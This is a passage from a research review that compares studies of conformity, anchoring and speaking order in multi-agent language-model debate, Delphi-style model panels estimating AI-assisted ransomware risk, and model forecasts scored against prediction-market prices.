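| Accuracy of the team's final answer | 66.4% | 68.8% |

When the stronger model spoke last, its influence fell by 21 points, but the team's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. About 45% of questions had a countable winner, so the order changed who won on roughly 9% of all questions. Working alone, the stronger models answered 62.3% of questions correctly and the weaker ones 41.3%. That gap can only come from questions where they disagreed, so the stronger model was right up to 47 points more often on those. If order had shifted the outcome regardless of who was right, the team's accuracy would have fallen by about four points. The smaller drop suggests that the stronger models gave way more readily when they were wrong.

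The experiment doesn't separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of a majority. A model that speaks last has already read answers from two copies of the same weaker model, and those copies probably agree most of the time. A test with only two agents, or with three different models, would separate the two effects better.

Xu and colleagues also tried to restore the last speaker's influence with personality prompts. Prompting the stronger model to be less agreeable, meaning less ready to accommodate others' views, raised its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6. Making it more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. When the researchers also made the weaker models more agreeable, the stronger model won even more disagreements, but accuracy was lower than when they left the weaker models alone, so the weaker models evidently contributed something useful. Letting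 the stronger model speak first helped more than any of the personality prompts, and a developer who knows which model is stronger could do that instead.

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) found that speaking first was an advantage in debates between two agents. They gave the agents opposite sides of a topic, such as whether to ban junk food from schools, and told each to convince the other. The agent that spoke first won about 68% of debates with Llama-3.1-405B, 66% with gpt-oss-120b and 58% to 62% with a small Mistral model. The first speaker had the advantage whichever side it argued.

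Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that the opening argument acts as an anchor, or that models agree too readily with others. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers assigned both positions, so neither agent had made an estimate of its own. The second speaker also gets the first chance to concede. If each agent concedes with the same probability every time it replies, and debates last about eight turns, this order alone would give the first speaker 54% of the wins. The speaking order therefore accounts for only a small part of the advantage.

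The first speaker's influence can also fade during a debate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates between a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent in all six speaking orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes early on when the Republican spoke first, and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had opened the debate. These agents had assigned political identities to return to, unlike an agent estimating the number of disks in a jar.

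The first speaker's advantage is more likely to come from the double counting in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's theorem, where everything an agent hears from later speakers already contains part of the first speaker's opinion. The position of the first speaker's answer in the prompt probably isn't the cause. Zhang and colleagues (2026), cited by Xu and colleagues, rearranged independently written answers in the prompt and found that later ones had more influence.

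### The same model in simultaneous and sequential debate

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared the two procedures directly in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They used 1,000 disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated for up to four rounds which of five verdicts to give each post.

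In simultaneous debate, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas when debating Claude and 0.6% when debating Gemini, while Claude changed its own in 28.2% and Gemini in 41.2%. In sequential ("round-robin") debate, however, GPT-4.1 was the most conformist of the three.

In the first round, GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered separately. When GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict, they agreed on nearly 90%, so GPT-4.1 apparently adopted Claude's view in about 70% of the cases where they would otherwise have differed. When Claude answered second, they agreed on only 40%, well below the 66% for separate answers. This suggests that reading GPT-4.1's verdict made Claude more likely to disagree.

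Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated that GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were multiplied by 8.3 if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, and by 9.2 for each other model that had already given that verdict in the current round. For Claude, the figures were 4.4 and 1.0 (no change).

The figure of 8.3 does not isolate anchoring, because the equation controls for each model's general preference for certain verdicts and for differences between dilemmas, but not for the verdict a particular model tends to give on a particular dilemma. A model whose existing inclination would lead it to the same verdict in a fresh context would appear just as anchored to its earlier answer.

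The contrast between the two procedures is better evidence of commitment. GPT-4.1 had the same latent prior in both, but it gave a verdict before reading Claude's only in simultaneous debate. Stating an answer first seems to have led it to resist Claude's view rather than adopt it. However, it had also written an explanation by then, so some of its resistance may have come from having an argument to consult.

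Other models don't follow this pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as firm as GPT-4.1 in simultaneous debate, but in sequential debate, a verdict given earlier in the debate roughly halved the odds that it would give the same one. The debate format therefore matters a lot for some models, and its effect on a new model is hard to predict. All the models in the main experiment are now outdated. Because the dilemmas have no correct answers, the results also don't show whether conforming made the verdicts better or worse.

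### Debate against reconsidering alone

A model may change its answer during a debate simply because it was asked to answer again. To measure this, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran the same number of rounds as in the debate without showing the agents one another's answers. They used five instances of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 4,900 multiple-choice questions.

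The instances disagreed on 1,048 questions. On nearly all of these, each instance started from its first answer and answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other four answers, and seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them. The last column gives the number of tokens, a rough measure of the computation used.

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
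|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing others' answers | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

Agents were individually more accurate after full debate than after reconsidering alone, but their majority answer was right equally often in both conditions. On 107 questions the majority was right only after debate, and on another 107 it was right only after reconsidering alone. A study that reported only individual accuracy would have missed that debate did not make the group's answer more accurate overall.

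The agents changed 37% of their answers when reconsidering alone and 47% when they saw the others' answers. Attributing every change in a debate to the influence of other agents would therefore overestimate that influence several times over. The rate for reconsidering alone ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same questions.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of control with three small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Three copies of a model separately answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety, then either debated or reconsidered alone for three rounds. On questions with a reference answer, debate scored 1.2 points higher than a simple vote over the first answers for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points could be due to chance.

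Debate had a clearer effect on agreement. All three agents gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. To express how much independent judgement remained, Batra and colleagues calculated a number of effective voters:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × correlation)

The correlation measures how strongly the agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. At 0, three agents count as three effective voters, and at 1, they count as one. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, debating groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters (a correlation of at least 0.90), and groups whose agents reconsidered alone had 1.70 to 2.10 (a correlation of at most 0.38).

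When the number of effective voters is low, three matching answers at the end of a debate are hardly better evidence than one. The agents' first answers are a better guide to how uncertain the group is. A low number doesn't mean that debate produced worse answers, because agents that always agree are right or wrong together even if discussion led them to the truth.

### Why the first majority usually wins

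Three agents that answer separately often split two to one. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, when such groups became unanimous within three rounds, they chose the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. By round twelve, 94% to 99% of groups that had started in disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone.

The majority's success rate is less striking given that random copying would produce a rate of 67%. If every agent kept adopting the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, itself included, each answer's chance of winning would equal its initial share of the group. A majority of two out of three would win two thirds of the time, even though no agent was attached to its own answer or gave extra weight to popular ones. The observed rates show that debate amplified the initial majority only moderately.

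There are at least three possible reasons for this amplification. The majority's members may be anchored on their own answers, the dissenter may conform, or the majority may simply be right more often and have better arguments. Whether a study can distinguish them depends on its controls:

| Study | Separate first answers | Order changed | Reconsidering alone | Correct answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
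| Xu and colleagues | Collected outside the debate | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | In simultaneous debates | Yes | No | No |
| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | No, positions assigned | Yes | No | No |
| Hao and colleagues | Yes | In a side test | Yes | Yes |
| Batra and colleagues | Yes | In a side test | Yes | For 1,700 of 2,400 questions |

Anchoring alone can't explain unanimity, because it would keep both the two majority members and the dissenter at their first answers, and the group would stay split. At most, it explains why the majority rarely adopts the dissenter's answer.

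There is good evidence that agents in these experiments stick to their own answers. On a set of hard science questions, Hao and colleagues found that two separate first answers from GPT-4o differed 22.4% of the time. When they gave the model an earlier answer and asked it to answer again, it changed that answer only 8.8% of the time, or 16.7% if the prompt explicitly told it to reconsider. The visible answer therefore made the model more consistent than it was in a fresh context.

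To test whether agents favour answers labelled as their own, Batra and colleagues swapped the text labelled as the agent's previous answer with the text labelled as another agent's. Labelling a text as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent chose the answer in it by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the same text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. The label's effect is cleaner evidence of commitment than the relabelling test by Kumaran and colleagues, because the prompt gave no new information about either author's reliability. In another test, Batra and colleagues blocked the model's access to the end of its own earlier response at the moment it chose an answer. The other agents' influence then grew by 14% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma, so an agent's own text slightly reduces the influence of others.

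Conformity would explain why dissenters give in. The best test is to show an agent the others' answers without their reasoning. When Hao and colleagues did this, agents switched to another agent's answer in 29.3% of the cases where they had kept their own after reconsidering alone. That figure probably overstates conformity, because some agents might have changed their answers anyway if they had reconsidered alone a second time. Another agent's answer is also some evidence of what is correct, so even a sensible agent would sometimes adopt it.

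The number of agents behind an answer has a powerful effect. Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peer answers and varied how many were correct:

| Correct answers among the four peers | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A lone correct peer was about as persuasive to GPT-4o as a lone wrong one, which is roughly what would be expected if the model had merely counted votes. It was right 14.0% of the time when only one peer was correct, and wrong 10.8% of the time when three peers were correct and one was wrong. Counting votes is risky when the peers are copies of one model and share its mistakes.

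Agents also switch to correct answers partly because the majority is right more often. To test for this, Hao and colleagues compared agents whose first answers had equal support from the others. When agents saw only each other's answers, 33% of those that were wrong and had at least one correct peer switched to the correct answer, while 24% of those that were right switched to a wrong one. The agents could therefore recognise a better answer to some extent, regardless of how many others gave it. But about half of the agents that started wrong and stayed wrong when reconsidering alone had no correct peer to learn from.

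Other agents' reasoning can sway a model more than their answers do, but it does not reliably lead the model to the right answer. In Batra and colleagues' tests on Qwen, the reasoning without the final answer moved the model's choice about twice as far as the answer alone. Among agents in Hao and colleagues' experiment that changed their answers only after reading the reasoning, 146 went from wrong to right and 166 from right to wrong. In a further test, on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, adding a plausible but false explanation to a wrong answer raised how often GPT-4o adopted it from 64% to 87%. The rate also rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

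An agent may also decide to change its answer before it writes its explanation. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, before they had written any reasoning, and made them choose at once. In 65% of Qwen's changes during debate, the forced choice matched the answer it would go on to give, compared with 22% of its changes when reconsidering alone. The gap was similar for Gemma and smaller for Llama. The agent's own written argument therefore can't be taken as the cause of the change, though a quick decision may still be a good one, since the agent had just read other agents' arguments.

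### When debate barely changes the answers

Recent models don't always converge when they debate. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions about political and social issues. The models were newer than those in the other experiments and included three versions of GPT-5.6. The agents first answered separately, then replied to one another's arguments under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

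The agents expressed strong agreement with 71% to 96% of each other's messages when told to be friendly, and with only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. But they rarely changed their answers to the survey questions. In debates between two agents, they switched options on 4% to 5% of turns, and across all the groups, 92% to 97% of final choices matched the first choices.

It is unclear how much of this stability comes from anchoring. The agents could see their first answers throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they kept an answer because they had already stated it or because a latent prior would have produced it again. Many agents probably also started in agreement and had no reason to switch. Batra and colleagues' unanimity figures, by contrast, come only from groups that started out divided.

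To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, Qian replaced a peer's message with neutral filler of about the same length. Compared with filler, a disagreeing argument often moved Qwen3.8-27B from complete to partial agreement with its own earlier reasoning, but it rarely did so for Inkling, the other model tested. An argument can therefore weaken a model's support for its reasons without changing its answer, and a count of changed answers would miss this effect.

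### Reducing conformity without losing corrections

Hao and colleagues found that telling agents to think independently, a possible remedy if conformity makes groups repeat the majority's mistakes, did not detectably change accuracy. They gave the instruction to the fifth of agents that they predicted were most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Changes from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, but changes from wrong to right fell by 2.1. The prediction did not distinguish agents that should change their answers from those that should not.

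Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, tried to make influence among agents more selective. They describe "blind conformity" as a minority abandoning its own reasoning to match the majority. They add a small controller that decides which other answers each agent reads in the next round and how much randomness to allow in its reply, based on how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. They train the controller on questions with known answers.

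With Qwen3-8B, the controller averaged 72.3% accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a majority vote. On four sets of other questions, it reached 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for debate and 68.2% for the vote. It also used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate. Accuracy fell when every agent read all the others and when no agent read any, so the choice of what to read seems to matter.

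These results are weaker evidence about conformity than about accuracy. Wu and colleagues mainly compared accuracy and token use, not how often a correct minority switched to a wrong majority's answer. The controller was rewarded only for a correct final answer, so it may have learned to protect correct minorities or to improve the group's answers in some other way.

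## Delphi-style panels of language models for risk estimates and forecasts

Wu and colleagues' controller limits conformity by choosing which answers each agent reads. A Delphi panel more simply shows everyone the same anonymous summary. Researchers now run such panels with language models in place of experts, mainly to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly. The main example is *Scalable Delphi*, by Lorenz and Fritz (2026). (Tobias Lorenz is not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, but Lorenz and Fritz repeated one expert study with GPT-5.1 in 11 minutes, for $11.

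### Building a panel from one model

Lorenz and Fritz build a panel from five copies of one model, giving each copy a persona, or short description of an expert. Their cybersecurity panel has a defence specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. The copies follow the Delphi procedure, giving reasons with their separate first estimates. Another copy acts as mediator and summarises the range, the mean and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without recommending a figure. The panel's answer is the mean or median of the second-round estimates.

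The paper is unclear whether panellists can see their own first estimates when they revise. Its formula for the second round includes the question, the evidence, the persona and the summary, but no earlier estimate. However, when Lorenz and Fritz replicated human studies, they let each panellist keep its conversation history. One panellist also identified itself as the outlier in an anonymous summary. The first estimates were therefore almost certainly visible, and no condition hid them, so the experiment can't separate the influence of a panellist's own estimate from that of the group's.

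Personas add only a little variety. Replacing the five expert personas with five identical "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) changed the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1. By comparison, two human panels differed by 16.6 points on the same questions.

### What the second round changed

One of the repeated studies was *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), in which nine security experts estimated how much AI of varying ability would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The table shows how far the model panellists' estimates differed on an average task, in percentage points.

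| Difference | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Between personas on the same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Between models with the same persona | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Revision removed about four fifths of the disagreement between personas but hardly any between models. This is partly because each panel used only one model, so GPT-5.1's panellists moved towards their own panel's mean without seeing any estimates from Opus.

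Agreement in the second round is therefore a poor sign of certainty. If two panels' estimates of the same quantity are 4.4 points apart, their errors must average at least 2.2 points, which is more than four times the remaining gap between personas. Someone who ran only one panel would see near-unanimity and nothing to indicate that error.

The models differed much more on open-ended counts. In one task, the models and human experts estimated how many criminal groups would carry out such attacks with help from the most capable AI considered, given a baseline of 10 without AI. The second-round median was 27 for GPT-5.1, 175 for Opus and 30 for the human experts. The two models were about as far apart in the first round, with means of 27 and 176.

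Human panellists converged too. Lorenz and Fritz report a measure of disagreement within each panel, which they don't define. It fell from 0.73 to 0.55 (25%) for the human experts, from 0.49 to 0.19 (61%) for Opus and from 0.10 to 0.08 (20%) for GPT-5.1. They call these drops similar, though Opus's was proportionally much larger. GPT-5.1's panellists started out closer together than either other panel ended up, so their small drop doesn't show that they resisted the group.

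Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between different base models, rather than by the final spread. That is sensible, although models trained on similar text may share errors that neither measure reveals.

The study's strongest accuracy results don't show whether revision helps, because every prediction came from a single round. Panels predicted how often AI agents succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, using the results of other agents. For GPT-5.1 and Opus, the predictions correlated with the true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the other agents' average. The panellists' stated ranges were too narrow to rely on, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the task set.

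### Two readings of a ransom

One question in the ransomware study shows how a starting figure can shape the estimates that follow. It asked for the average ransom across successful attacks, and the briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The human experts took the question to mean the amount per paying victim, as the study intended. In each model panel, four of the five panellists instead multiplied the two figures to get $165,000, then added a percentage for the help AI would provide.

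Their reading of the question was defensible, because an average across all successful attacks should include victims who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question, every panellist's first estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The models had used the wrong baseline because the question was ambiguous, and they stopped using it once the wording was clear.

The second round made the problem harder to notice. For the least capable AI, four Opus panellists had estimated between $170,000 and $180,000, and the fifth, which had read the question as intended, had estimated $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned that one expert was notably higher. The fifth panellist then cut its estimate to $275,000, giving as its reason that it was an outlier. Its weight of advice was

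(275 − 575) ÷ (254 − 575) = 0.93

compared with about 0.3 for people taking advice. The equivalent panellist in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its figure and suggested that the others were mixing up the size of a ransom with the chance of payment.

The mediator in the Opus panel could not have passed on that explanation, because the $165,000 figure appeared in the panellists' reasoning before they answered but not in the written reasons the mediator received. The wide gap in the first round was the best available clue that the panellists were answering different questions, and revision removed most of that gap.

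Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, argue that model panels have a negligible bandwagon effect because no panellist has a stronger personality than another. The Opus panellist's behaviour suggests otherwise, since it backed away from its estimate after seeing only an anonymous average. Bertolotti and Mari's own study can't test the claim, because each of its five rounds with GPT-4o mini produced new questions instead of revised estimates.

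A model panel can also start from scratch when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz reran a 2019 study of sea-level rise with measurements from after 2018 added to the briefing, and GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. In a fresh run the old estimates can't act as anchors, but the new measurements could. The added measurements were three departures from the earlier trend, each only 0.1 or 0.2 millimetres and smaller than its margin of error. Yet the median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that a shift this large was justified.

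### The same baselines for people and models

Murray and colleagues also ran a model panel, with five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their human experts had made estimates, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again privately, so they had more contact than a classic Delphi panel allows. The model panellists worked separately in a single round. Each wrote an initial estimate, considered its uncertainty and gave a final estimate in the same session. Both panels received baseline figures for a world without AI assistance.

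The model panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For counts and sums of money, the models' estimates were up to 70% lower than the experts'. When Murray and colleagues multiplied all the factors, the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk than the models' did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

Anchoring on the baselines would explain the models' low estimates, because a smaller increase stays closer to the baseline. A cautious view of what AI can do would also explain them, and a panel should give a relevant baseline considerable weight anyway. Experimenters could separate these explanations by randomly assigning different baselines to different panels. Baselines don't keep every model's estimates low, since the Opus panel started from the same 10 criminal groups as the human experts and estimated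 175. One of the nine experts gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

The models' narrow ranges also affected the estimates of risk. For counts and sums of money, Murray and colleagues used a formula in which

mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

An overly narrow range can bias a risk estimate as well as making it look too precise. For example, if the most likely number of attacks is 10 and the range is 5 to 100, the mean is 24. If a model keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the mean falls to 11. In two of the nine attack scenarios, the model panel's figures implied that current AI would *reduce* the risk, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to ranges narrower than those in the baseline.

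Murray and colleagues dropped the second round because it did not significantly change the quality of the models' estimates in early trials. Nobody knows the true values of these risk factors, so the study can't show whether revision makes a panel more accurate. One expert checked the models' figures for implausible values, but this check was not independent, because people who review finished figures may anchor on them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their baseline reviews.

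### Market prices and crowd forecasts

Forecasts of real events are a better test, because the outcomes become known. Many forecasting systems show the model a price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 55 cents implies a probability of about 55%. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

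A market price combines many people's information, so moving a forecast towards it is usually sensible. The scores can help distinguish sensible use of the price from anchoring. The model relied on the price too much if its forecasts would score better further from it, and too little if they would score better closer to it.

In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found too little reliance. GPT-5.1 forecast, for 856 contracts, whether companies would use particular words in their next call with investors.

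| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model with no context | 0.264 |
| Model with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 |
| The same, plus the market price | 0.167 |
| The same, plus an instruction to start from the price and update it | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% the updated forecast | 0.139 |

Seeing the price helped the model a great deal, but the model would have done even better by copying the price. The last row shows a mixture that keeps only 30% of each move the model made away from the price. For example, if the price is 45% and the model answers 80%, the mixture is 55.5%. Kim and colleagues chose this weight because it worked well on separate data, which suggests that the model had moved about three times too far. The mixture did only slightly better than the price alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

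Departing from the market price hurt the model's accuracy most when the market was confident. In 14 cases, the model rated an event unlikely when the price was above 70%, and its forecast was closer to the outcome than the price in only one. It did better on contracts priced between 50% and 60%, where its forecast was closer in 17 of 30 such disagreements.

Whether a model should depart from the market price depends on what else it knows. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIA Forecaster* on 76 market questions from ForecastBench, a standard collection of forecasting questions. The price alone scored 0.096, where lower is better. Without web search, their model scored 0.116, or 0.103 when it saw the price, so it too would have done better by copying the price. With search, it scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it. A model with good evidence of its own can therefore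 use a price without simply copying it.

Such gains over the market are hard to achieve. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared a new system with three that led the ForecastBench rankings in April 2026, all of which were given the crowd's forecast. On market questions, two of the three scored slightly worse than the crowd's forecast alone. Murphy's system had the largest advantage over the crowd, and even that could be due to chance.

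Models also tend to give less extreme probabilities than the market. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave models news and market prices and found that their forecasts followed the prices closely but were seldom as close to certainty. The comparison covers only events that happened, where any forecast below the price looks like a mistake. Across all events, GPT-5 scored about the same as the market (0.184 against 0.187), so its caution evidently did little harm.

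Alur and colleagues describe a similar tendency to hedge towards 50%, which looks more like a latent prior than an effect of any number in the prompt. They corrected it by multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. This lowered the Brier score of an average of ten forecasts from 0.114 to 0.108 on 498 questions, without further deliberation.

None of these studies showed models a false price, which would be the cleanest test of anchoring. In an experiment by Jhang that came close to that test, two recent models moved almost halfway towards wrong figures from a supposedly reliable source. Models may therefore depart too readily from good prices but still move too far towards a bad one.

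### Revision scored against outcomes

Alur and colleagues also compared separate forecasts with the result of deliberating over them. Ten copies of their system researched each question independently, and a supervisor model then read all ten forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

| How the ten forecasts were combined | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor chooses the best forecast | 0.1191 |
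| Supervisor writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor searches for missing facts, then revises if confident | 0.1125 |

When the supervisor read the forecasts without gathering new information, its result was worse than their average. Alur and colleagues found that it gave outliers too much weight, the opposite of what happened to the outlier in the ransom case. With further searches, the supervisor did slightly better than the average, and the system kept the average unless the supervisor was highly confident in its revision. The gain may not carry over to other systems, since Murphy found in preliminary tests that a similar supervisor did worse than a simple average. The supervisor had made no forecast of its own before reading the others, so neither test measures how strongly a model's own first estimate anchors it.

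Murphy's main experiment comes closer. After each search, the model wrote down its current probability with a summary of the evidence, and both stayed in its context. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, five separate runs agreed much more on market questions with this record than with only the search history. The standard deviation between runs fell from 0.094 to 0.030 for Pro and from 0.105 to 0.032 for Flash. Accuracy also improved, as the square root of the Brier score fell by 25% for Pro and 19% for Flash. GPT-5.4 showed neither change.

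Closer agreement therefore doesn't always mean false certainty, and a visible earlier estimate can accompany better forecasts when new evidence keeps arriving. Murphy doesn't know why the method helped. The running estimate may have kept the Gemini models closer to the crowd's forecast, which was also in the prompt, since both models did worse than the crowd without the estimate and better with it. The evidence summary might have helped just as much, but the experiment didn't test it separately from the probability.

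## Tests of independent first rounds and hidden estimates

Murphy's Gemini models forecast better when they could see their running estimates, so hiding an estimate may not be worthwhile. Whether it is depends on whose influence one wants to remove. An independent first round prevents participants from influencing each other's first answers, but they can usually see their own first answer when they revise it. Hiding that answer removes its influence too. Neither procedure removes an error that every participant would have made anyway.

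### Private first estimates in human groups

Delphi panels start with a private round and then limit how people communicate. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hanea and colleagues helped to develop, starts the same way but lets people talk. Experts first research a question and answer it privately. They then see one another's anonymous answers and discuss them, mainly to share evidence and check that they all read the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

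In *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol for Structured Expert Judgement* (2018), Hanea, McBride and colleagues used forecasts of geopolitical events to test whether discussion made the experts' estimates too dependent on each other. The loss of independence was modest, and gains in the group's accuracy made up for it. The protocol always begins with private answers, so the result doesn't show how much more dependent the estimates would have been without them.

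Software teams use a quicker version called planning poker. Each person chooses a card with an estimate of the work a task needs, and everyone turns their cards over at once. The people with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and the team plays again until it agrees. In *Using Planning Poker for Combining Expert Estimates in Software Projects*, Moløkken-Østvold, Haugen and Benestad (2008) had a team use the method for half of a project's tasks. The agreed estimates were more accurate than the average of the same people's individual estimates, but no more accurate than the estimates that individual experts made in the usual way for the other half of the tasks.

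Planning poker can also make a shared error worse. In *On Using Planning Poker for Estimating User Stories* (2012), Mahnič and Hovelja reported that student teams were too optimistic about their work and that planning poker made them more so. Experts who estimated the same tasks came much closer to the true effort, and their agreed estimates tended to be more accurate than the averages of their individual estimates. Simultaneous cards are meant to stop the first speaker from anchoring the rest, but they can't help a team whose members all underestimate the work for the same reason. Neither study compared simultaneous cards with estimates spoken in turn, so the benefit of hiding the cards remains an assumption.

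### Separate first answers from language models

Researchers have run the comparison missing from the planning poker studies on language models. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, had three copies of Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona, discuss yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. In an ordinary discussion, the first agent wrote an answer, and the others read it and often just improved on it. The researchers then tried four changes. The similarity column shows how close in meaning the agents' final answers were, based on numerical representations of the answers, with 1 being identical.

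| Procedure | Similarity of answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 0.888 | 58.3% |
| Separate first drafts, then discussion | 0.870 | 62.8% |
| Separate first drafts, then only the previous round's solutions | 0.845 | 65.7% |
| Instruction to be critical | 0.843 | 59.4% |
| Agents share reasoning but not final answers | 0.916 | 51.9% |

Separate drafts helped, and limiting communication after the drafts helped more. Kaesberg and colleagues report a gain of 3.3 points from separate drafts, although these averages differ by 4.5. They conclude that more varied answers lead to better decisions, but the instruction to be critical made answers as varied as the best procedure did and improved results by only 1.1 points. Variety seems to help much more when it comes from separate attempts at the question than when it comes from a prompt.

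In the last row, agents that saw one another's reasoning but not the final answers became more alike and less accurate. Hiding an estimate may therefore do little to make the next answer independent if the reasoning behind it is still visible.

These results all come from one small, outdated model on one set of questions. With the larger Llama 3 70B, group discussion beat a single model reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

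A model can also produce separate answers within a single response. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *ParaThinker* that a reasoning model's opening steps commit it to one approach, which they call tunnel vision. To test this, they took solutions in which a small model had reached a wrong answer to a competition problem, kept the first 100 to 1,600 tokens, and had the same model continue from there. The longer the flawed opening, the less often the model reached the right answer. They did not try equally long openings from successful solutions, so some of the drop may occur because mistakes are harder to spot in a long text.

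As a remedy, they train the model to write several lines of reasoning, each without access to the others, and then a final answer with access to all of them. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of math problems, with each method limited to about 128,000 tokens in total.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One long line of reasoning | 49.8% | 68.9% |
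| Eight separate lines, majority vote | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| Eight separate lines, combined by ParaThinker | 63.2% | 77.0% |
| Eight separate lines, pasted into one prompt for the original model | 35.7% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement over one long line of reasoning came from separate answers and a simple vote. The trained combination added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one. When the untrained model had to read all eight lines and write a final answer, it did worse than with one line. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how models track positions in very long texts, so it isn't evidence of anchoring, but it does mean that the benefit of separate work can be lost when the lines are combined. Running the lines in parallel took ParaThinker only about 7% longer, though each line still requires computation.

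Voting also did well against debate in a comparison by Choi and colleagues. A vote among five separate answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 72.4% over seven sets of questions, compared with 69.9% for the best form of debate and 62.0% for a single agent. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, voting's lead came entirely from arithmetic, where it scored 99% against 76% for two rounds of ordinary debate, and from school mathematics, where it scored 94% against 89%. Debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points on the other five sets. A vote easily removes calculation slips because they vary from one attempt to the next, but it can't fix a gap in medical knowledge that recurs in every attempt.

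### Why copies of one model are not independent

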